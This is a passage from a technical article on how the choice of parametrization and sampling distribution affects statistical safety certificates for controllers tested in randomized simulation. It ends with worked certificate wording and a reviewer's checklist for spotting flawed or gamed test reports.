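For average performance, the worst case sometimes follows from the shape of the performance function. When a high average is bad, drawing a parameter uniformly is the worst choice if the function is convex in that parameter (its graph curves upwards), while holding it at its nominal value is the worst if the function is concave. Lagoa and Barmish applied this to a network of nine resistors, three of which varied by up to 80% and the others by up to 10%. The highest average gain in the class, 0.186, came from holding the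 three most uncertain resistors fixed and drawing the other six uniformly. Drawing all nine uniformly gave 0.155.

### Symmetric in mass or symmetric in log-mass

The uniformity principle covers a whole class of distributions, but it does not avoid the parametrization problem, because the conditions that define the class are stated in terms of the parameter. A density that is symmetric in mass is not symmetric in log-mass, so changing the parametrization changes the class.

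Suppose a robot must carry loads of 0.1 to 10 kilograms and succeeds with loads between 0.126 and 7.94 kilograms. In base-10 logarithms, the loads range from −1 to 1 and the good set from −0.9 to 0.9. The good set is convex and symmetric about the midpoint, which corresponds to 1 kilogram. The principle therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 0.9/1 = 0.90 for every distribution in the class defined in log-mass.

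In kilograms, the midpoint of the range is 5.05. The good set extends 4.92 kilograms below it but only 2.89 above, so it isn't symmetric. It is still an interval containing the nominal value, so the version for unirectangular sets applies, and the guaranteed probability is

(7.94 − 0.126)/(10 − 0.1) = 0.79.

Both guarantees are correct, but they cover classes that have no distribution in common. Every distribution in the class defined in log-mass has a median load of 1 kilogram, while every distribution in the class defined in mass has a median of 5.05 kilograms. An engineer who reports "at least 90% for any symmetric distribution that falls off from the nominal value" has left out the uniform distribution over mass, under which the robot succeeds only 79% of the time.

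The gap can be much wider. The table gives the guaranteed success probability for this robot and for two controllers from earlier sections. In each case, the nominal value is the midpoint of the range.

| Controller and range | Class defined in θ | Class defined in log θ | Class defined in 1/θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds from 0.126 to 7.94 kg; range 0.1 to 10 kg | 79% | 90% | 79% |
| Drops loads above 5 kg; range 0.1 to 10 kg | 0% | 85% | 99% |
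| Braking fails if μ is below 0.2; range 0.1 to 1.0 | 89% | 70% | 0% |

The zeros arise because the nominal value lies in the failure set. For the robot in the second row, the nominal load is 5.05 kg, just above the limit. The robot would fail every time in a factory that always produced the nominal load, although it succeeds with probability 49.5% when mass is drawn uniformly. For the braking controller, the midpoint of the range of 1/μ is 5.5, which corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.18.

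Under a weaker assumption, the uniform draw over the full range is no longer the worst case, but the guarantee still depends on the parametrization. *Probabilistic enhancement of classical robustness margins* (2000) drops the symmetry assumption and requires only that the density have a single peak. If the good set is convex, the engineer has to check only a finite number of truncated uniform distributions. With one parameter and a peak at the nominal value, two are enough, one over the lower half of the range and one over the upper half. If the parameter is log-mass, the guarantee for the robot in the first row remains 90%, because the good set covers 90% of each half. If it is mass, the guarantee falls from 79% to 58%, because the robot can carry only 58% of the upper half.

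Averages have the same problem. Lagoa and Barmish open their survey with a mass on a spring whose stiffness k lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For a slowly varying force, the displacement per unit of force is approximately 1/k. Its average is 2.00 if k stays close to its midpoint and 2.31 if k is uniform, which is the highest average that any distribution in the class gives. An engineer who describes the same spring by its compliance, 1/k, gets a range of 1.25 to 5. Every distribution that is symmetric about the midpoint of that range has an average of 3.125, well above the worst case of 2.31 found using stiffness.

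The polynomial result also depends on the parametrization, because it covers only symmetric, independent errors in the coefficients. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) point out in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that such coefficients are complicated functions of physical parameters. In their example of a draining tank, one coefficient is proportional to one over the square root of the liquid level. If the level varies from 1 to 9 metres, its midpoint is 5 metres, but the midpoint of the coefficient's range corresponds to a level of 2.25 metres.

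### Two results for failure sets of any shape

Bai and colleagues wanted a reason for uniform sampling that would not depend on the shape of the good set. They proved two theorems.

In the first argument, the size of a set is its probability under a chosen distribution F. Suppose somebody samples from a distribution F₁ and knows only that the failure set has size s. The failure set could be any set of that size. Among these sets, the largest probability under F₁ is at least s, and the smallest is at most s. Both equal s when F₁ is F, so sampling from F keeps the largest probability as low as possible and the smallest as high as possible. If "size" means ordinary volume, F is the uniform distribution.

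Bai and colleagues call the result unsurprising because the worst-case distribution is "whatever distribution is used to define 'volume'". Likewise, in the earlier table of worst cases, a 5% bound certified under either the uniform or the log-uniform draw can rise under the other. The theorem therefore supports either draw, depending on the scale the engineer uses to measure the failure set.

The second theorem concerns a search for the worst performance. Let u be a performance measure, such as braking distance, over a range rescaled to length 1. It is Lipschitz with constant L if changing the parameter by d never changes u by more than L times d. A tester draws N values and records the largest u. Bai and colleagues ask how large N must be for this record to come within ε of the true maximum, with a given confidence, whatever the function is. They conclude that the uniform draw needs the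 fewest samples. Any other density is lower than the uniform one somewhere. If u has its peak there and falls away as steeply as L allows, only draws within ε/L of the peak are good enough, and the other density produces fewer of them. (The proof passes over a complication at the ends of the range, where part of the peak is cut off. A draw with some extra weight there can do better than the uniform one.)

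L also depends on the parametrization. For the car braking from 20 metres per second, the distance is 20.4/μ metres. When the range of μ from 0.1 to 1.0 is rescaled to length 1, the steepest slope is about 1,835 metres. When the range of 1/μ is rescaled in the same way, the slope is about 183 metres everywhere. To come within 10 metres of the longest braking distance with 99.9% confidence, a tester who calculates N from L needs 1,265 tests with uniform draws of μ, but 124 with uniform draws of 1/μ. The theorem applies to both, because each choice of parameter has its own set of Lipschitz functions. A tester who knows that braking distance is proportional to 1/μ has a good reason to draw 1/μ uniformly in this search, but that reason comes from the physics of braking rather than from the theorem.

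The number of samples the theorem requires also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as Bai and colleagues note. With one parameter, a peak that covers a tenth of the range takes 66 uniform draws to hit with 99.9% confidence. With three, a peak that covers a tenth of each range takes about 6,900. The 135 tests behind a 5% violation bound, by contrast, are enough for any number of parameters.

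### What the engineer has to know

Of these results, the uniformity principle gives the most useful defence of uniform sampling, but it requires knowing how the parameter varies. The real values have to scatter around a nominal value, and the engineer has to know in which quantity the scatter is symmetric.

A manufacturing process can supply this knowledge, because the factory aims for a target value and the engineer can measure a few hundred parts. For the capacitor between 30 and 70 microfarads, the median would be 50 if the class should be defined in capacitance, 45.8 if in log-capacitance, and 42 if in one over the capacitance. A few hundred measurements will usually distinguish these medians unless the scatter is very wide.

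Manufactured parts also have the advantage that their tolerances are often narrow. Suppose a part varies by up to 5% and a controller copes with deviations of up to 4.5%. The guaranteed success probability is 90.0% whether the class is defined in the parameter or in its logarithm, so the defence works best where the choice of parameter matters least.

The assumed range also has to be right. Chen, Aravena and Zhou compare two controllers for a system with two parameters that follow normal distributions around their nominal values. The first controller is stable over the whole assumed range, and the second is unstable on 0.02% of it. Uniform tests would therefore favour the first. But 9% of the real cases fall outside the range, and over all cases the first controller is unstable 2.3% of the time, 112 times as often as the second. The normal distributions are symmetric and decrease away from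 the nominal values, as the principle requires, so only the assumed limits are wrong.

Independence can matter even more. Suppose the four-legged robot from earlier, with a separate friction draw for each foot, falls only if all four coefficients are below 0.2. Its good set is unirectangular, so the uniform distribution gives the highest failure probability in the class, about 0.015%. If all four feet instead stand on one floor whose coefficient is uniform over the same range, the robot falls in 11% of cases. The 0.015% figure is not an upper bound for this floor because the class contains only distributions with independent coefficients.

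Friction on an unknown surface does not meet the conditions. The differences between asphalt, snow and ice are not errors around a target value, and the midpoint of the range, 0.55, has no special status. Symmetry about 0.55 would require a coefficient of 0.15 to be as common as one of 0.95. The other condition would require icy roads never to be more common than snowy ones. A delivery van in a northern winter might spend 30% of its driving time on roads with a coefficient below 0.2, well above the supposed worst case of 11%. The same objection applies to warehouse loads, which differ because customers order different things.

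A single known surface is a better candidate. Karyotakis and colleagues found that repeated friction estimates on one stretch of wet asphalt spanned only 0.07, and a factory floor with a specified coating has a nominal friction coefficient, just as a capacitor has a nominal capacitance. Someone still has to measure whether the coefficient scatters evenly around that value and whether it changes as the floor gets wet or worn.

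## Choosing a distribution and stating the guarantee

Most engineers certifying a controller don't have a coated factory floor or a batch of capacitors to measure, but they still have to pick a sampling distribution. If they have records of how the parameter varies, they should sample from those. If they don't, they can list the parametrizations a customer might reasonably use and certify the controller under all of them, which often takes only a few hundred tests. They can also certify it for a set of distributions, or prove that it works over the parameter's entire range.

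### Measured frequencies

Suppose a warehouse weighs 135 loads, picked independently and at random from those the robot arm will carry. The engineer simulates one test with each recorded load, and the arm drops none. The engineer can then be 99.9% confident that the arm will drop at most 5% of the warehouse's loads, provided that the simulator is accurate. The engineer does not have to choose between a uniform distribution over mass and one over log-mass, because the simulated masses come from real loads. The guarantee requires no tests on a real robot.

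With only 40 recorded loads, the formula ε = 1 − β^(1/N) gives a bound of 15.9%. Simulating each load several times doesn't lower the bound, because a repeated load is not a new draw from the warehouse.

If developers cannot measure a parameter directly, they can infer it from how the real machine moves. Offline domain randomization does this before training. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a version that uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state of the real system, the action taken and the state that followed. The method fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters. It calculates each transition's probability in the simulator, averaged over that distribution, and selects the mean and covariance that make the whole data set most probable.

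Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to a point mass at the true parameter value as the amount of data grows. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the simulator reproduce the real system at some parameter value and that the data be informative enough to identify that value. The theorem concerns estimation in the limit of infinite data and does not bound a controller's violation probability.

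It also assumes that there is one true value, which suits a fixed unknown such as the mass of a particular robot's arm. Roads differ from day to day, but 135 draws from a distribution that has shrunk to a single road test practically only that road.

Some data don't determine the parameter. If a car never braked harder than 2 m/s², its recordings show that μ was at least 0.2, but not whether it was 0.3 or 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but without further assumptions they can't say how large this set is.

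The normal shape, which they describe as only a modelling choice, also matters when data are scarce. A normal distribution for μ with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 puts 2.3% of its probability below 0.1. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 0.06% there.

### Certifying several draws at once

An engineer without records can list K plausible parametrizations. For the braking controller, these might be μ (the simulator's input), 1/μ (which is proportional to braking distance), and log μ. The engineer then aims to show that the violation probability is at most 5% under each of the three uniform draws, with μ ranging from 0.1 to 1.0, and with 99.9% confidence that all three bounds hold.

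The most direct method is to take a separate sample for each draw. Dividing β = 0.001 by three allows each sample an error probability of 0.00033, which requires 157 clean tests per draw, or 471 in total. The chance that any of the three bounds is false is then at most 0.001, even if the engineer reports bounds only for the draws that passed.

An engineer who issues a certificate only when all three samples are clean does not need to divide β. The certificate is false if the violation probability exceeds 5% under at least one draw. But to issue it, the engineer would need all 135 tests from that draw to be clean, which has a probability below 0.001. So 3 × 135 = 405 tests are enough.

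The engineer can also pool the draws. Before each test, the program picks one of the K distributions with equal probability and draws the parameter from it. The tests are then independent draws from the equal mixture P̄, and for any failure set F,

P̄(F) = (P₁(F) + … + P_K(F))/K ≥ P_k(F)/K for every k,

because none of the terms is negative. If P̄(F) is at most ε/K, then P_k(F) is at most ε for every k. All K bounds follow from a single statement about P̄, so the confidence is still 1 − β. With K = 3, the engineer has to certify 1.67% under the mixture, which takes 412 clean tests. This is seven more than three samples of 135, because chance now decides how many tests come from each distribution.

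Certifying ε/K is more cautious than necessary here, because all three draws cover the whole range. It would be the right level if a failure set could have a high probability under one draw and none under the others. The density of each draw is at most 2.01 times that of the mixture, a maximum reached at the two ends of the range. By the density-ratio rule, certifying 5%/2.01 under the mixture is enough, which takes 275 tests.

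Madhusudanarao and Singh worked out which sampling distribution needs the fewest tests by this rule. Its density at each parameter value is the highest of the K densities there, scaled so that the total probability is 1. They prove this for a finite number of parameter values, and the argument carries over to densities. Let m(θ) be the highest of the K densities at θ, and C the integral of m over the range. If a sampling density q keeps every density ratio at or below M, then m(θ) ≤ M · q(θ) everywhere, and integrating both sides gives C ≤ M. The largest ratio is therefore at least C for any sampling density, and it equals C for m/C.

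For the three friction draws, C is 1.54. The draw uniform in 1/μ has the highest density below μ = 0.256, the draw uniform in μ has it above 0.391, and the log-uniform draw has it in between. To sample from m/C, the program does the following:

- in 44% of tests, it draws 1/μ uniformly between 3.91 and 10;
- in 12%, it draws log μ uniformly between log 0.256 and log 0.391;
- in 44%, it draws μ uniformly between 0.391 and 1.

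The table compares the number of clean tests that each method needs for a 5% bound under all three draws.

| Sampling method | Clean tests |
|---|---|
| Uniform in μ only, density-ratio rule | 1,379 |
| Three separate samples, β divided by three | 471 |
| Equal mixture, certified at ε/3 | 412 |
| Three separate samples, certificate only if all are clean | 405 |
| Log-uniform only, density-ratio rule | 350 |
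| Equal mixture, density-ratio rule | 275 |
| Highest of the three densities, rescaled | 209 |

The ε/K rule is still useful when the engineer can sample from a distribution but has no formula for its density, as with the output of somebody else's program. When the formulas are available, the rescaled maximum is clearly better, and adding similar draws to the list requires few extra tests. For example, adding a draw uniform in the square root of μ raises the requirement from 209 tests to 210, whereas under the ε/K rule it raises it from 412 to 550.

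The list of distributions to cover grows quickly with the number of parameters. If there are three parameters, each with a largest value ten times its smallest, covering a uniform and a log-uniform draw of each means covering eight combinations. To sample from their equal mixture, the program tosses a separate coin for each parameter to choose between the two draws. Certifying ε/8 then takes 1,102 clean tests. If the program instead draws each parameter from the rescaled maximum of its two densities, C is 1.27³, or 2.04, and 279 tests are enough. Covering just the log-uniform combination with uniform draws took about 8,250 tests by the density-ratio rule.

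A bound that holds for every distribution on the list also holds for any weighted average of them. It may not hold for other distributions, and no finite list can cover every parametrization. After 209 clean tests from the rescaled maximum, the bound is 9.5% for a draw that is uniform in braking distance on a 5% downhill grade.

### Bounds over a set of distributions

To guard against distributions that nobody thought to list, an engineer can require that the violation probability stay below ε under every distribution in a set. Researchers call this an "ambiguous chance constraint". The set usually contains every distribution within a certain distance of a central one, and the engineer has to choose both the centre and the distance.

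Madhusudanarao and Singh use the set of all densities that never exceed C times a reference density. If the reference is uniform in μ and C is 2, then 273 uniformly sampled tests without a violation support a 5% bound on the violation probability for every density in the set. The log-uniform density is outside the set because it reaches 3.9 times the reference, and its violation probability could still be 8.8% after those tests. Centring the set on a uniform density therefore requires choosing a parametrization.

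The distance between two distributions can also depend on the parametrization, but f-divergences, such as the total variation distance and χ², do not. An f-divergence is the average of some function of the density ratio, and a reparametrization multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio and the divergence stay the same. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018) gives this invariance for all f-divergences. The total variation distance from the log-uniform draw is 0.27 both to the draw uniform in μ and to the draw uniform in 1/μ, whichever quantity the engineer uses to calculate it.

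The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, depends on the scale of the parameter's axis. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along that axis, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) defines it through |w − w′|, the gap between two values of the disturbance, which changes with the scale. Measured in μ, the log-uniform draw is 0.135 from the draw uniform in 1/μ and 0.159 from the draw uniform in μ. Measured in 1/μ, these distances are 1.59 and 1.35, so the order reverses. A set of radius 0.14 around the log-uniform draw, measured in μ, therefore includes the draw uniform in 1/μ and excludes the draw uniform in μ, while a set of radius 1.4, measured in 1/μ, includes the draw uniform in μ and excludes the draw uniform in 1/μ.

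This sensitivity to scale is deliberate. *Information Geometry Connecting Wasserstein Distance and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2017) recommends the Wasserstein distance when the distance between values is meaningful. *When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry* (2022) points out that the Wasserstein distance stays finite when two distributions have no values in common, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another f-divergence) becomes infinite. So an engineer can use the Wasserstein distance to compare a certificate that starts at μ = 0.1 with a customer's distribution that starts at 0.06, even though the density ratio is infinite.

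However, clean tests alone can't support a bound over a Wasserstein set. Suppose the arm drops only loads within a gram of 5 kilograms. Uniform tests between 1 and 10 kilograms will almost never hit that range, but changing the nearby loads to exactly 5 kilograms can raise the probability of a drop to 15%, with an average change of only 50 grams across all loads. Lam and Li cite a result that explains this. The worst violation probability over a Wasserstein set equals the probability, under the central distribution, of an enlarged failure set that includes everything within a certain distance of a failure.

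The engineer must therefore know how the controller behaves near the tested values. Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006), who used a related distance, required the design to work at every value within a fixed distance of each sampled one, a requirement that Madhusudanarao and Singh consider intractable in general. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, certify learned controllers for environments that differ from the training environment. Their bound on the loss of performance depends on the operator norm of the closed-loop system, roughly the most it can amplify a disturbance. They obtain a computable bound for linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time, but such a bound is seldom available for a neural network in a robot simulator.

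Sets based on f-divergences avoid this problem, but they can require many more tests. The χ² distance from the draw uniform in μ to the log-uniform draw is 0.53. Guaranteeing 5% for every distribution within that distance takes about 1,700 clean uniform tests, compared with 507 for the log-uniform draw alone. The set still excludes the draw uniform in 1/μ, which is at a distance of 2.7.

These methods make the most sense when data determine the centre and size of the set. If the set contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − α, and the simulated tests have confidence 1 − β, Lam and Li's guarantee holds for the true distribution with confidence 1 − α − β. Extra simulation reduces β but not α. Guaranteeing that a Wasserstein set contains the true distribution becomes much harder as the number of parameters grows. *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport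 ambiguity sets* (2025) calls this the curse of dimensionality.

Lam and Li restrict the set to one family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and show that the central member is then not always the best distribution to sample from. In their example, the parameter is normal with a known standard deviation, but its mean could be up to one standard deviation above or below the estimate. About four measurements would leave this much uncertainty about the mean at 95% confidence. If tests sampled from the central normal distribution certify a violation probability of at most 5%, the true probability could be as high as 26%. That worst case falls to 11.6% if the tests are sampled from a normal distribution with twice the variance, and to 9.95% if they are sampled from an equal mixture of the two extreme distributions. The mixture gives the lowest figure because it puts more tests where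 the extreme distributions put their probability. The choice of family is still an assumption, and assuming that μ is normal gives a different family from assuming that log μ is normal.

### Proving safety over the whole range

A proof that the failure set is empty holds under every parametrization, and sometimes the proof is easy. For example, a car that brakes fully from 20 metres per second stops in a shorter distance on a road with more friction. If one calculation shows that a gap is long enough at μ = 0.1, the lowest friction in the range, then the gap is long enough over the whole range and no tests are needed.

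A learned controller may not be so predictable. It could brake later when its sensors indicate good grip, and so pass on ice but fail on a wet road. The engineer has to show that more friction never turns a success into a failure, or prove that the safety margin can't change much between tested friction values.

A guarantee for the worst case also tends to produce a cautious design. The braking car needs a gap of 204 metres to be safe over the whole range, while the gap chosen from a uniform draw of μ was 141 metres. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) describe the same trade-off in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*. Robust control designs for the worst case and provides guarantees, but is often too pessimistic. Domain randomization optimizes the average and largely lacks guarantees. For linear systems, their theorem shows that training on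 random draws finds the controller with the best average performance, but only if the matrices that describe the possible systems differ by less than about 1/50,000. The theorem doesn't certify safety over a wide range of friction.

The range remains an assumption even in a proof. If the lowest friction coefficient is 0.06 instead of 0.1, the car needs 340 metres.

Proving that the controller works over part of the range can tighten the bounds obtained from tests. After 135 clean tests that were uniform in μ, the failure probability could still be as high as 16.1% under the log-uniform draw and 34.5% under the draw uniform in 1/μ. If the engineer proves that the controller works for every μ up to 0.2, the worst failure set consistent with the 5% bound runs from 0.2 to 0.245. These limits then fall to 8.8% and 10.2% without any further tests. It is therefore useful to analyse the end of the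 range where the density ratio is highest.

### Writing the certificate

Before the first test, the engineer should write down the controller version, the range, the sampling distribution, the number of tests and the number of permitted failures. For ε = 5% and β = 0.001, a plan needs 135 tests if it permits no failures and 181 if it permits one. Choosing between these plans after seeing a failure invalidates the stated confidence.

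Suppose a supplier writes:

> The emergency braking controller passed 135 simulations with uniformly randomized friction. With 99.9% confidence, it is safe in at least 95% of road conditions.

A customer can't tell what the range was, whether "friction" means the tyre's coefficient or the combined one, or what happened to the number after the program drew it. "95% of road conditions" sounds like a share of real roads, which nobody measured. If the supplier's log has the details, the same 135 tests support a more useful statement:

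> Version 4.1 of the controller stopped the simulated car before the obstacle in all 135 tests. In each test, the car travelled at 20 metres per second on a flat road, and the obstacle appeared 210 metres ahead. For each test, the program independently drew a friction coefficient μ uniformly between 0.1 and 1.0 and kept it fixed during the test. This is the combined coefficient between tyre and road, the same for all four wheels and for static and dynamic friction. The program did not clip or round the values, and the log contains every run. We fixed the controller, the range and the number of tests before the first draw. With 99.9% confidence, the probability of failure under this distribution is at most 5%. The bound rises to 16.1% if μ is log-uniform over the same range, and to 34.5% if 1/μ is uniform. These percentages do not predict how often the car will fail to stop in traffic. The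 tests do not cover μ below 0.1, other speeds, slopes, or wheels on different surfaces.

The longer version sounds weaker, but a customer can use it. A customer with a different distribution can calculate the density ratio and convert the bound. It would also help to describe the worst case in physical terms: the tests can't rule out a controller that fails on every road with μ below 0.145. Engineers can judge that statement without thinking about distributions.

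If the supplier had run 209 tests from the rescaled maximum of the three densities with no failures, the third paragraph could give 5% for all three draws, but the second would have to describe the three-part sampling procedure.

If the simulator has many parameters, the certificate needs a table with one row per parameter, listing the quantity, range, distribution and any processing. Restating the bound for every combination of parametrizations is impractical, but the supplier can restate it for one or two that matter to the customer, such as the one where every parameter with a wide range is drawn log-uniformly. The supplier can also attach the sampling density so that others can convert the bound themselves.

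### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer needs the certificate, the configuration files and their history, and the log of every run. The reviewer can find the most common faults by asking the following questions.

1. *Which quantity did the program draw?* A certificate that says only "randomized uniformly" leaves this open. The logged values can also contradict a certificate that is specific. If the range is wide, counting the values below the midpoint of its logarithmic scale usually reveals the mismatch.

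2. *Where does the range come from?* Round limits without a source suggest a guess. Measurements outside the range, such as the coefficients down to 0.06 for mixed ice and snow, show that the certificate leaves out real cases.

3. *Do N, ε and β agree?* A claim of 2% at 99.9% confidence from 135 clean tests is wrong, because it would need 342.

4. *Did every test use a new draw?* If the log contains fewer distinct values of a continuous parameter than tests, the program reused some.

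5. *Is every run in the log?* Gaps in the run numbers point to discarded runs. An unusual shortage of values at one end of the range suggests that the program removed the difficult cases, perhaps because the simulation crashed there.

6. *Did anyone start again after a failure?* If the developers restart the count after each failure, a controller with a violation probability of 5% will eventually pass 135 tests in a row. This takes about 20,000 tests on average, which a fast simulator may finish in hours. Several random seeds for one certificate, or a certified series that begins at run 7,412, are signs of this.

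7. *Did the controller change after the draws?* The controller's file is then newer than the first test, or the test seed is one that the developers had already used for training or repairs.

8. *Does the text treat the bound as a frequency?* Phrases such as "95% of journeys" or "in normal operation" need data on how often each parameter value occurs. If the certificate cites none, the percentage describes only the chosen distribution.

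9. *Did anyone change the range or the parametrization after seeing failures?* A braking controller that fails below μ = 0.2 will pass every test if somebody raises the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.2. A robot that drops every heavy load may likewise pass if somebody switches from mass to one over the mass. The signs are a limit just beyond the value at which an earlier run failed, an odd limit such as 0.21 among round ones, a configuration file that changed between a failed series and a clean one, or a parametrization that differs from the project's earlier reports for no stated reason. A fresh sample from the new distribution can still support a correct claim about that distribution. If the developers had a good reason for the change, such as a decision not to operate the car on ice, the certificate should give the reason and list the failures that led to it.
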